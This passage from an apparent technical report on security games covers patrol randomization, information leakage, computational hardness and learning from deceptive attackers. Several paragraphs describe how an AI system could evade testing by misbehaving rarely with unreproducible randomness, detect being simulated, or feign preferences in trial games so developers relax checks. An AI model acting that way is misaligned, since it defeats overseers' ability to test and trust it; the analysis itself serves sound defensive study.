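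Showing the models their earlier choices replaced one pattern with another. Asked for an even split over ten decisions, five of the six models switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time. An evader who always bet on a switch would beat these five models at least four times in five. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 in 48 expected from coin tosses.

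Foster then let the models request random numbers. In the second task, the average gap between the stated and actual probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce. In the game, the models had to decide whether to request a number, and some seldom did. Gemma 4 requested one in only 7% of decisions when the prizes were lopsided. Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied the models' choices could earn 4% to 14% more against four of them than in equilibrium. Against Haiku and Luna, which requested numbers most of the time, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

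The experiments suggest that a language model picking patrols without a tool is at least as predictable as a person, although none of the three commercial models was its maker's strongest and the prizes were not paid out. An evader can also learn the model's tendencies away from the patrols, by asking the same model the same questions.

### Schedules set or changed by hand

The Los Angeles airport police who put up checkpoints on alternate days achieved the right coverage if they wanted 50%, but their schedule had no randomness. Foster recommends auditing how often a model makes each choice, but the airport police would have passed that audit. A useful audit also checks how often one choice follows another, as the Gemini models seemed to do with their opponents' moves in Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games.

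People can also spoil a good random schedule by changing results that don't look random. Suppose a supervisor thinks that three days in a row at the same door does not look random, and moves the guard to the other door whenever the coin gives the same result a third time. The evader then knows that the guard will switch after any two days at the same door, which happens on one day in three. The evader wins all of those days and half of the others, or two-thirds of all days. Real coin tosses often give the same result three times running, and a defender has to leave those runs in the schedule.

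ARMOR, the airport scheduling program, let officers force or forbid a checkpoint. If officers choose the post themselves on one day in five, and the evader can work out what they will choose, the guard is in the same position as one with 80 coin tosses for 100 days, and the evader wins 60% of the time. The evader cannot exploit an override it cannot predict, such as one based on a secret tip. But it may well predict extra guards after an alarm, or fewer on a public holiday, and it can set off the alarm itself.

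Officers can often use what they know without giving up random selection. If they think an attack on the north door is more likely this week, they can raise its coverage to 80% and let the program choose each day.

### What one sighting gives away

An evader can exploit even a perfectly random draw by seeing the result before attacking. With one guard and two targets, an evader who sees the guard at A knows that B is open. In the game with targets worth 3 and 1, observing either target before attacking raises the evader's average gain from 0.75 to 1.5, the same as predicting the draw would.

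With more guards and targets, a single sighting reveals less, but it nearly always reveals something, because a guard at one target cannot be at another. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) calls this the curse of correlation. It proves that if a defender uses all its guards, watching any target that is only sometimes guarded reveals information about the others.

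In one example, two rangers protect four areas of a park in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. A standard program calculates how much coverage each area should have at each time, then achieves it by randomly choosing one of three patrol plans each day. A poacher watches the top-left area in the morning.

- If a ranger is there, the day's plan must be plan 3, which leaves two particular areas empty in the afternoon.
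- If no ranger is there, it must be plan 1 or plan 2, and both leave the bottom-left area empty in the afternoon.

Either way, the poacher knows of an area with no ranger in the afternoon. This can happen even when the coverage probabilities are exactly right. The poacher doesn't need to know those probabilities, only which sightings are correlated.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) calculates how much a defender loses when information leaks. In its example, a defender has two guards for four targets in a zero-sum game. The defender gets 1 for stopping an attack on target 1 or 2, and loses 2 if the attack succeeds. At target 3 or 4, it gets 2 for stopping an attack and loses 1 otherwise. The defender does best by covering targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which gives it an average of 0 if nothing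 leaks.

The table shows how the defender's payoff under four plans depends on what the evader sees before attacking. The figures for target 2 and the whole row for the most random plan are calculated from the same payoffs.

| Plan | Evader sees nothing | Evader sees target 1 | Evader sees target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Mix all six pairs, with odds chosen by the researchers | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
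| Mix all six pairs as randomly as the coverage allows | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Always guard 1, and choose the other target at random | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.44 |

The first three plans give every target the same coverage. The first plan does worst because an evader who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are both open. Mixing all six pairs makes that sighting less informative, although an evader who sees target 1 unguarded still attacks it at once.

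If the defender knows that the evader is watching target 1, the best plan is to guard target 1 every day and target 2 on five days in nine, so that watching target 1 reveals nothing. But this plan does worst of all if the evader is watching target 2 instead. An evader watching target 2 could lead the defender to choose this plan by spreading a rumour that it was watching target 1.

### The most random plan with the same coverage

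Xu, Dughmi and colleagues recommend a simple rule for a defender who doesn't know what the evader can see. The defender works out the best coverage in the usual way, then uses the plan with the highest entropy among those that achieve it. The defender loses nothing if there is no leak, because the coverage has not changed, and doesn't have to guess which target the evader watches.

Standard scheduling programs look for a plan that mixes only a few patrols, because that is quicker to compute. In simulated air marshal schedules with 100 flights, the standard program mixed 53 different assignments on average. Of 100,000 assignments drawn from the most random plan, 99,997 were different.

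No program could list so many assignments with their probabilities, so the method draws one at a time. To draw with the right odds, it has to count the possible patrols, weighting each according to the places it covers. The count is manageable for two rangers. The program works forward through the day, and for each pair of places it adds up all the ways the rangers could have got there from their possible places one step earlier.

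The computation needed grows quickly with the number of rangers. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues prove that the general problem is intractable in the worst case, even with only two time steps. They give fast methods for a small, fixed number of patrollers and for air marshals on round trips. For other cases they offer a shortcut called CARD, which builds a new random mixture of patrols each time it runs, always with the right coverage. CARD usually performed slightly worse than the exact method.

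They compared both methods with the 2015 program, which calculates the best plan against a particular leak. That program was so slow that it could handle only 25 to 30 targets, while the new methods solved games with 300 targets in under two minutes. In random games with 20 targets and six guards, the older program did better than the new methods when the defender knew exactly which target was leaking, but worse when the defender was unsure or the evader had invented the leak.

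They also simulated two patrollers covering nine areas over nine time steps, with an evader who watches some areas at the start and attacks at the end. Against the most random plan, an evader who watched six of the nine areas did little better than one who saw nothing. Against the standard plan, the evader did better the more areas it watched. Early observations matter less over a long day because a patroller's starting point becomes a weaker predictor of where they will be later. If the evader attacked right after watching, its observations would lose more of their value only if the defender could move just as fast.

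These were all simulations, with randomly generated payoffs and evaders who followed a fixed rule. When the paper appeared, the Federal Air Marshal Service was testing the method but had not yet put it into use.

### An evader who can run a copy of the defender

A program is easier to simulate exactly than a human guard, because anyone who has a copy can run it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it is about to do. The paper was written with people simulating AI systems in mind, but an evader can use the same idea against a defender that relies on software.

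They prove that in a zero-sum game, the chance to simulate never hurts the simulator and never helps the other player. To apply their model to the game with targets worth 3 and 1, suppose the evader can run a copy of the scheduling program before attacking, which reduces its payoff by *c*. Against the usual 75% coverage of A, knowing which target is guarded raises the evader's average gain from 0.75 to 1.5, so running the copy is worthwhile if *c* is less than 0.75.

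The defender can respond by sending the guard to A more often, which leaves the evader less to find out. In equilibrium, the coverage of A rises to 1 − *c*/3, and the evader runs the copy a third of the time and otherwise attacks B. If *c* is 0.30, the coverage is 90%. For any *c* between 0 and 0.75, the defender loses 1 on average, the same as if it never moved the guard from A. Making the program harder to simulate therefore doesn't help the defender until *c* reaches 0.75.

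All this assumes that the copy makes the same random choices as the original. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets the simulator learn the other player's probabilities but not the result of the draw.

They explain the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Bob sends a robot that picks each move with probability 1/3, using random numbers that nobody else can predict. His opponent can simulate the robot but learns only that each move has a probability of 1/3, which is useless. If Bob instead chooses at random among three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, his opponent can learn the move by simulating the robot he sends. Bob's move is equally random in both cases, but in the second case he picks it before his opponent simulates the robot.

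A program with a stored seed can be as predictable as the robot that always plays rock. An evader who copies the program and its seed can run the copy ahead of time to see next week's patrols, however good the random number generator is. If the program instead draws fresh random numbers from a physical source at the last moment, a copy reveals only the probabilities. The evader already knows these in the standard security game, so in the game with targets worth 3 and 1, the evader's expected payoff returns to 0.75.

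Unpredictable randomness protects an evader in the same way when people do the simulating. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues describe an investor, Alice, who can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000, and if it cheats, Alice loses everything. If she can pay a small fee to learn exactly what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which both are better off than without simulation.

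When Alice can learn only the robot's probabilities, she doesn't lend. Once she has paid to look, she would lend to a robot that cooperates just over 83% of the time, so Bob can send one that does. But her expected gain on that loan is too small to cover the fee, so she has no reason to look. If she doesn't look, Bob has no reason to be honest, so she keeps her money.

People who test an AI system before trusting it are in Alice's position. If the system can use random numbers that its testers cannot reproduce, and misbehaves one time in a thousand, a thousand test runs have a 37% chance of showing nothing wrong. Even testers who learn the rate cannot predict when the system will misbehave. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer add that simulation works only if the simulated system cannot tell it is being simulated, and they expect this to become harder to ensure as AI systems grow more capable.

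## Computational hardness: which side large games favour

An equilibrium plan protects a defender only if the defender can compute it. This takes a line of algebra with two targets, but can take too long to be practical with thousands of flights. An evader that calculates better than the defender may therefore have a lasting advantage in large games, depending on whether its own calculations are harder than the defender's.

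### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. A method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million of them when *n* is 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Five classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for everything in NP.
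- PPAD contains certain problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows a fast way to find it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is one of the hardest.
- EXPTIME contains problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.
- NEXP is like NP, except that checking the evidence may take exponential time.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. For NP-hard problems in general, that conclusion depends on P and NP being different, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. These labels describe the worst case, so an NP-hard problem can still have many easy instances.

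### Guards, routes and several attackers

A large number of possible postings does not alone make the problem hard, because the defender can work with the probability that each target is covered, as IRIS did for air marshals. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, show how to find the best coverage probabilities in polynomial time when each guard protects a single target.

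Their method takes the targets one by one. It assumes the evader will attack that target and finds the best coverage for the defender, provided no other target looks better to the evader. This is a linear program, a problem whose goal and limits are weighted sums, and computers solve it quickly. The defender then picks the best of these solutions. In the original two-target game, assuming an attack on A gives a loss of 1/4 and assuming an attack on B gives 3/4, so the defender chooses the first solution.

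The program still has to turn coverage into actual postings. Suppose guard 1 should be at A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and guard 2, who cannot work at A, should be at B and C with probabilities of 40% and 60%. If each guard drew a post separately, both would turn up at the same target 24% of the time. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees a mixture of joint postings that avoids this:

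| Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 20% |
| A | C | 30% |
| B | C | 30% |
| C | B | 20% |

Each guard is at each target as often as planned, and they never meet.

The method can fail when one guard covers several targets on a route. Take two flights from the United States to Europe, A and B, and two flights back, C and D. One air marshal can fly A then C, or B then D. The other can fly A then D, or B then C. If each marshal chooses between the two trips with equal probability, every flight seems to have 100% coverage, because each marshal is on it half the time. But any trip by the first marshal shares a flight with any trip by the second, so one of the four flights always has no marshal. The marshals therefore can't give all four flights more than 75% coverage.

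Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this difficulty is not just a fault of one method. Their results for a single attack are:

| | One target per guard | One flight out and one back | Any two targets | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable guards | P | P | P | NP-hard |
| Guards with different abilities | P | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The step from two targets to three matters because of a well-known puzzle, which is to decide whether you can choose from a list of permitted groups of three so that every object in a set is included exactly once. It is NP-hard, though the version with pairs is easy. Korzhyk and colleagues turn each object into a target and each group into a route, with just enough guards to cover every target if their routes never overlap. The defender can protect every target all the time only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast program for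 the security game would also solve the puzzle quickly. The game is zero-sum, so ignoring the evader's preferences doesn't make the problem any easier.

A different difficulty arises when the defender does not know which of several types of attacker it faces, as in ARMOR. Each type may choose a different target, so the defender may have to consider every combination of choices. With ten targets and six types, there are a million combinations, each with its own linear program. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard.

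This second difficulty comes from trying to exploit attackers' preferences. A defender who settles for the maximin plan needs to solve only one linear program, however many attacker types there are, as long as each guard protects one target.

### The hardest security games are half covered

A police force can't tell from NP-hardness alone how long its own scheduling program will run. *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games* (Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe, 2012) measured the running times of eight programs on games with random payoffs. It compared games by dividing the number of guards available by the number beyond which more guards would add nothing. For example, if there are 15 targets and each guard covers one, eight guards give a ratio of 8/15, or 0.53. For patrols that make a tour, it used the length of the tour instead of the number of guards.

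In every kind of game tested, the programs took longest when this ratio was as close to 0.5 as possible. The table gives some of the average times at the peak, on an ordinary computer of the period.

| Game | Resources used, out of the most that would help | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 targets, two attacker types, program lists every posting | 8 of 15 guards | 27.9 seconds |
| 75 targets, two attacker types, program uses coverage only | 37 of 75 guards | 1.8 seconds |
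| 100 flights, up to four on each marshal's tour | 10 of 20 marshals | 28.9 seconds |
| Eight targets, two patrollers on tours, several attackers | Half the tour length | 144 seconds |

The number of possible guard placements explains part of this. There are about two million ways to place five guards among 50 targets and 126 trillion ways to place 25. But the program that uses only coverage also slows down most near one half, even though it never lists the placements, so their number can't be the whole explanation.

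Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe, in *A Study of Phase Transitions in Security Games*, connect the peak with a sudden change in what the defender can achieve. They fix a payoff, equal to the median result at a ratio of 0.5, and measure how often the defender can reach it in a random game. By construction, the defender succeeds about half the time at 0.5, but success goes abruptly from almost never to almost always as the ratio passes that point, and the change is steeper with more targets. Borderline cases take the most computation, because a program can easily recognise when the payoff is clearly within reach or clearly out of it.

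Careful planning also seems to help most in this region. With 50 targets and payoffs between −10 and 10, the best plan beat a naive one by 5.07 points at a ratio of 0.5 and by 0.21 at a ratio of 1. The naive plan ranks targets by their value to the attacker, then spreads the guards evenly over the top ones, with two targets per guard. At a ratio of 0.5 that includes every target, so the ranking has no effect. A slightly less naive plan would probably have narrowed the gap.

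The researchers point out that earlier comparisons of programs had mostly used ratios between 0.1 and 0.3, where the games are easier. Even so, their hardest games took minutes at most to solve. That is fast enough for an airport that makes a new schedule each week, but too slow for a computer network that changes every few seconds. Solving times also rise steeply once patrols can make tours, since the slowest games in the table have only eight targets.

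### Chases and teams

When the evader can run, the defender has to plan for every position that could arise. In the mathematical game of cops and robbers, cops and a robber stand at the junctions of a road map. The cops choose their places first, then the robber does, and the two sides take turns moving along roads or staying put. Everyone can see everyone else. The cops win if one of them lands on the robber.

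A program can determine who wins by working backwards. It first marks every arrangement in which an officer has caught the robber. It then marks any arrangement from which the officers can move to a marked one, or from which every move by the robber leads to a marked one, and repeats this step until there are no more to mark. The robber can avoid capture forever from any arrangement left unmarked.

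With 100 junctions and two officers, there are a million possible arrangements of the officers and the evader, or two million counting whose turn it is. Each extra officer multiplies the number by 100, so with ten officers it is about 10²². William Kinnersley proved in 2015 that the general problem, with any number of officers, is EXPTIME-complete.

This problem is equally hard for both sides, because deciding whether the officers can win also decides whether the robber can escape. But a robber may not need to solve the general problem. Suppose every junction has at least four roads and no loop of roads passes through fewer than five junctions. An officer can then threaten at most one of the junctions next to the robber, since threatening two would require a shorter loop, so three officers always leave a safe exit. A robber who starts somewhere safe can escape forever by looking one move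 ahead, and the officers cannot prevent this without at least a fourth officer, however well they plan.

Hidden information makes planning harder still, especially for a team. In 2007, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk studied games between two teams whose members see different parts of the situation and can't simply pool what they know. Even with no opponent, deciding whether such a team can expect a positive reward is NEXP-complete. A full plan has to specify what each member does after every possible series of observations, and the number of these series grows exponentially with the length of the game.

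Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that an opposing team raises the difficulty of planning to the complexity class NEXP with an NP oracle. Roughly, the planner must find an exponentially long plan and then determine whether the other team can counter it, which is itself a hard problem.

An evader whose parts share everything they observe counts as one player, and computer scientists believe that planning is easier for one player than for a divided team. Several copies of an AI system with a common memory would have this advantage over guards who cannot talk to each other. Guards who share all their sightings by radio would also count as one player and have the same advantage over a divided team.

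### One good reply to one plan

In a zero-sum game, the defender looks for the plan with the best worst case, so it has to consider every reply to every plan it might use, while the evader only has to reply to the plan the defender has chosen.

The gap is widest in the air marshal games. The defender's problem is NP-hard, but the evader can ignore the marshals' complicated routes. An evader who knows how often each flight carries a marshal only has to calculate the expected payoff for each flight and choose the flight with the highest one. This takes no special intelligence, and a defender who runs out of computing time will probably leave a weakness the evader can exploit.

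But the defender can find the evader's best reply just as easily. Before using a plan, it can do the same 100 sums and learn how bad the worst attack would be. Suppose a scheduling program stops early with a plan under which the best attack is worth 0.80 to the evader. The defender may never learn whether a better plan exists, but it knows that no evader, however clever, can expect more than 0.80 against this one.

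The evader's best reply can also be hard to compute. Suppose a smuggler has to cross a city where the police put up several checkpoints each day, drawn as a set from a list of 1,000 possible sets. The smuggler knows the list but not the day's draw. If the checkpoints were independent of each other, the smuggler could give each road a number reflecting its risk and use an ordinary route planner to find the safest route almost instantly.

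With joint draws, the risk a road adds depends on the other roads in the route. Two roads that each have a checkpoint on 10% of days carry a combined risk of 10% if the checkpoints always go up on the same days, and 20% if they never do. The smuggler has to find the route that meets a checkpoint in the fewest of the 1,000 sets, which is NP-hard.

The difficulty of computing the best reply protects the defender less reliably than a good plan does. The smuggler needs only a route that is safe enough, and may find one by trying a few thousand. The police can no longer be sure of the worst case, because they would have to solve the smuggler's problem to calculate it. KataGo's developers were in this position. Nobody could calculate the best reply to their Go program, but adversaries found replies that were good enough to beat it.

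### Solving a game without listing every plan

Defenders have ways to solve games that are far too large to write down. The double oracle method starts with a few options for each side and adds others only when they turn out to matter. It repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game that contains only the options found so far.
2. Find the defender's best reply, among all its possible postings, to the evader's solution of the small game.
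3. Find the evader's best reply, among all its possible attacks, to the defender's solution.
4. Add any reply that improves on the small game's result. If neither does, stop.

When the method stops, neither side can gain by switching to a strategy outside the small game, so the small game's solution is also an equilibrium of the full game.

For example, take the zero-sum game with targets A and B, worth 3 and 1, and add 98 targets worth 0.5 each, still with one guard.

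| Round | Guard's options | Evader's options | Evader's gain in the small game | Better reply found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 | Evader: attack B, for 1 |
| 2 | A | A, B | 1 | Guard: go to B, for a loss of 0 |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 0.75 | None |

In the third round the guard covers A three days in four. Attacking any of the other 98 targets would gain the evader only 0.5, so neither the evader nor the guard has a reason to go to them. The method had to check these targets when looking for replies, but it never added them to the small game.

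In the worst case, the method adds every option. It also has to find best responses, which may itself be NP-hard. Korzhyk and colleagues use a related method for interchangeable guards who each cover two targets. Their method starts with a few of the exponentially many constraints in a linear program, solves the program, looks for a constraint that the solution violates, adds it and repeats. This takes polynomial time because finding a violated constraint means choosing the best pairs, and efficient algorithms exist for that.

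Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is better suited to long games with hidden information, such as poker. It grew out of a simpler method, regret matching, in which two copies of a program play each other many times. After each round, each copy calculates its regret for every action, meaning how much more it would have earned so far by always choosing that action. In the next round, it chooses at random among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to those regrets.

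In the game with only A and B, both sides start by choosing each with equal probability. The guard soon regrets not having been at A more and stays there for the next seven rounds. Meanwhile, the evader switches to B, so the guard's regret for B grows, and in the tenth round the guard moves entirely to B. Copying the guard's behaviour from a single round could give a very poor plan, but the two sides' average behaviour approaches the equilibrium, in which the guard is at A three-quarters of the time.

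CFR keeps a separate record of regrets for every situation that a player can tell apart from others. It weights each by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead there if the player were trying to reach it, which is why it is called "counterfactual". As Milec and colleagues note, programs built on this approach became superhuman at no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. (Those programs also simplify the game and do further calculations during play.)

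### What an approximate equilibrium guarantees

These methods usually stop before reaching an exact equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, stopping early lowers the defender's payoff by at most the exploitability of its plan.

With regret matching, the defender can also calculate in advance a limit on how exploitable the resulting plan will be. In the game with targets worth 3 and 1, the standard bound on the exploitability of the guard's average plan is 0.085 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0085 after a million. Guaranteeing each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many rounds, though in practice the methods often do better than the bound.

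An exploitability of 0.01 a day can still add up to as much as 3.65 over a year, nearly five times the evader's expected payoff from a single day at equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, a nearly right plan may also be far worse than the best one, as in the original two-target game, where the defender's loss jumps suddenly.

The guarantee also applies only to the game that the program solved. If the programmers merged similar positions to make the game manageable, a plan with low exploitability in the simplified game may still be highly exploitable in the real one. A defender can be sure only after calculating the evader's best reply in the full game. When that is impossible, searching for weaknesses can show that a plan is exploitable, but not that it is safe.

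### The evader's own limits

Worst-case hardness applies to AI systems as much as to people. If solving a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, an evader with a million times more computing power than the defender can only handle problems where n is about 20 larger. A cleverer evader might find a better method, but no method makes an EXPTIME-complete problem easy.

This limit concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, so it matters less than it seems to. An evader can often wait for a day or choose a place where its problem is easy, but the defender has to protect every place on every day.

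Milec and colleagues studied how hard it is to take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In their model, a perfectly rational player commits to a strategy and the opponent responds with quantal errors. They prove that finding the rational player's best strategy is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, even if the game is zero-sum. They had in mind a rational program playing against people who err, so the result also applies when the program is the evader and the people are the defenders.

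Their proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. The rational player puts each number into one of two groups, and the opponent, without seeing how, then chooses a group. The rational player receives the sum of the chosen group, so the opponent prefers the smaller one and usually picks it. The rational player therefore does best by making the groups equal. (It could also get this result by tossing a coin for every number, so the full proof adds a second game that makes coin-tossing costly.)

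For the numbers 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the perfect division is 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, which gives the rational player 15. Suppose the rational player finds only a division into 16 and 14. An opponent with λ = 1 picks the smaller group 88% of the time, so the rational player's expected payoff is 14.24, only 5% less than with the perfect division. The proof shows that the exact optimum is hard to find, but it is much weaker evidence that getting close is hard.

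Their experiments suggest that a player can get a good part of the benefit in practice. One method, a variant of CFR, trains against an opponent who sometimes makes quantal errors and otherwise plays perfectly. They tested it on a version of Goofspiel, a card game with secret bids, that has almost 100 million possible histories. Ordinary CFR scored 1.19 points above the value of the game against the erring opponent, while the variant scored 2.41 points above it.

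The variant's extra gain came with a risk, because a perfect opponent could have beaten it by 3.85 points, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary CFR strategy. An evader who tries to profit from a defender's mistakes can likewise be exploited if the defender stops making them or was only faking them. But computing how to mislead an opponent who learns can also be hard.

The result also applies only to an evader whose strategy the defenders observe and react to, and who wants to steer those reactions over several moves. If the defenders have already fixed their coverage, however badly, an evader attacking a single target only has to compare the targets, which stays easy in large games.

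Limited memory restrains an evader even less. In repeated Matching Pennies, Ben-Porath's 1993 theorem implies that the player with the larger automaton keeps an advantage only if it is exponentially larger than the opponent's.

Suppose the guard chooses a list of 1,000 doors by tossing a coin for each one, then repeats that list forever, which takes a machine with 1,000 states. Suppose also that the evader's machine was built before the tosses. If it is in a given state when the list begins, the probability that it wins on more than 60% of the next 1,000 days is less than one in 480 million. If it has a million states, the probability that it would win that often from at least one of them is at most about 0.2%.

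The evader needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states to be certain of memorising the whole list. A memory of only 125 bytes has that many states, so the theorem doesn't protect a defender from an evader that can keep notes.

### Whether defenders can run the same solvers

If both sides can use the same software, an equilibrium solver is more useful to the defender. Once the defender plays an exact equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game, the evader can't use the solver to raise its average gain above the game's value. Human defenders also don't need to understand how the solver reached its answer, as long as they can check the plan's worst case.

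Computing demands need not rule this out. Malacaria and Zhang's optimiser handles large attack graphs in minutes, and Sokota and colleagues trained their Stratego program cheaply, although it has no proven limit on its exploitability.

A game that keeps changing is a harder test. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) considers a mobile computer network that machines join and leave. The defender hides honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder, on the links between machines, while the attacker picks a route to a valuable machine. The game is zero-sum. Each time a machine leaves, the defender's old plan may no longer be the best one, so the defender has to solve the game again.

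Their solver lists every possible placement of honeypots, and the list grows quickly. In a network with 40 links, there are 40 ways to place one honeypot, 780 ways to place two and 658,008 ways to place five. Sayed and colleagues therefore ask whether a language model could learn to predict the solver's answer without doing the calculation.

The tests used networks of 8 to 25 machines with a single honeypot, and covered 1,524 cases in which one machine had left the network. The table shows the average exploitability of the plans, in the game's points. The right-hand column covers only the 560 cases in which the missing machine had been on one of the attacker's possible routes.

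| Source of the plan | Exploitability, all cases | When the change affected a route |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 9 | 7 |
| Equal probability for every placement | 480 | 451 |
| Best language model without special training (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) | 511 | 531 |
| Best language model trained on the solver's answers (Mistral 7B) | 217 | 433 |

None of the ten untrained models did better overall than giving every placement the same probability, though the four commercial ones were their makers' cheaper versions. Training helped all six models that received it. But when the change affected a possible attack route, the best of them was only 4% less exploitable than equal probabilities, and the other five were worse. The trained models did well mainly when the change didn't affect the attacker's routes.

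Even the trained models' results call for caution. At least 28% of each model's answers weren't valid sets of probabilities, and the researchers scored those answers without correcting them. The training and test cases could also come from the same network with different machines removed, so the test doesn't show how the models would do on an unfamiliar network.

The language models were also slower, taking between 1.3 and 20.5 seconds per case, while the exact solver took 0.1. Sayed and colleagues argue that the models will be faster than the solver when there are more honeypots, because the solver's list of placements grows exponentially and a description of the network doesn't. But the models in their experiment received a list of all the placements and payoffs, which would grow in the same way. The argument also concerns only speed, and a plan produced quickly is no use if it is easy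 to exploit. A defender with more honeypots could first try a method such as double oracle, which doesn't need the full list.

For defending a small network, the exact solver is both faster and much safer than asking a language model. If a larger network changes faster than the solver can finish, the defender will sometimes be using a plan made for an earlier version of the network. An evader that waits for a change and recalculates its route first can attack before the defender has a new plan, even though both sides have the same software.

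Defenders can also make their own problem easier, which the evader usually can't do. In the example with four flights, the problem is hard because each marshal can make only certain trips. If both marshals could make any of the trips, one could fly A then C and the other B then D, covering every flight. Making marshals interchangeable also moves the general problem for such round trips from NP-hard to P. Training them for every route may be expensive, but the defender doesn't have to compute faster than the evader to benefit.

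## Learning from an evader who deceives

A solver needs the evader's payoffs, which the defender seldom knows. The defender can plan for any payoffs within a range, or list the possible evaders and give each a probability. It can also try different plans, watch what the evader attacks, and infer the payoffs from that. Gan, Guo and colleagues, whose two-target game appears in earlier sections, note that plans made without such learning are weaker. But when the defender learns from the evader's behaviour, the evader can influence what the defender learns.

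### How a defender learns payoffs

Suppose the defender in the two-target game doesn't know that A is worth three times as much as B to the evader. The defender covers A with probability 0.6 for a while, and the evader attacks A. It then tries 0.8, and the evader attacks B. The evader must switch targets somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, and each further trial halves the gap. After ten more trials, the defender has found the switching point, 0.75, to within a thousandth. At that point the two attacks are equally good for the evader, so A must be worth 0.75/0.25, or 3, times as much as B.

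Each step treats the attack as evidence of what the evader prefers, so the method works only if the evader always picks the target that is best for it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that all the research on learning from responses made this assumption. An evader who knows about the trials may gain by choosing a worse target for a while.

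### Pretending that A is worth less

The evader can act as if A were worth only 1, the same as B. It then attacks A when A's coverage is below one half and B when it is above. The defender finds a switching point of 0.5, concludes that the game is zero-sum, and commits to coverage of (1/2, 1/2). The evader then attacks A, which is consistent with its invented payoffs because they make the two targets equally good at that coverage.

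| | Coverage of A and B | Evader's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest evader | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Evader who acts as if A were worth 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

The evader loses some payoff by pretending while the defender is learning. When the defender tries a coverage of 0.6, the evader has to attack B for an expected payoff of 0.6, although attacking A would yield 1.2. Once the defender has settled on its plan, the evader gains an extra 0.75 a day from the lie, which makes up the loss in a single day. Gan, Guo and colleagues ignore the loss because they assume that the learning is short and the plan stays in use for a long time. The defender can't detect the lie from behaviour, because an evader who really valued A at 1 would have made the same choices.

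They prove that the same thing happens in every game of this kind. If the evader can imitate any payoffs, a lie that steers the defender to its maximin plan is always among the best. When the maximin plan guards every target some of the time and none all of the time, as it usually does, every best lie leads the defender to that plan, and pretending that the game is zero-sum is one of them.

The defender gains nothing by learning in this situation, since it could have used the maximin plan from the first day. But the evader cannot push the defender below the maximin payoff as long as it keeps acting as if its invented payoffs were real. The defender picks the best plan against those payoffs, and the maximin plan is always available.

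### When the evader drops the pretence

The result changes if the evader can stop pretending. Suppose it acts as if B were worth nine times as much as A, and the defender moves to coverage of (0.1, 0.9). While the evader attacks B, the defender loses an average of 0.1 a day and the evader gains the same amount. If the evader then switches to A, that attack is worth 2.7 to it, and the defender's expected loss is 0.9, far more than the maximin loss of 0.5.

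Gan, Guo and colleagues leave this possibility out because a change in behaviour would alert the defender. That is reasonable for poachers, who attack repeatedly for small gains, but an evader who needs to succeed only once has little reason to care what the defender learns afterwards. Developers take the same risk when they fit a model to an AI system's choices in trial games and then relax the checks that the system seemed not to test.

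A defender can limit the damage by staying close to the maximin plan. If it keeps the coverage of each target at or above 0.4, its expected loss can't exceed 0.6, whatever the evader has taught it. Against an honest evader, however, this precaution raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.4, because the defender can cover A only 60% of the time.

### Committing to a policy

The lie works because the defender always plays the best plan against whatever payoffs it has learned. Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest that the defender instead commit to a policy, a rule that fixes in advance which plan it will play for each set of payoffs it might learn. The evader knows the rule and decides which payoffs to act out.

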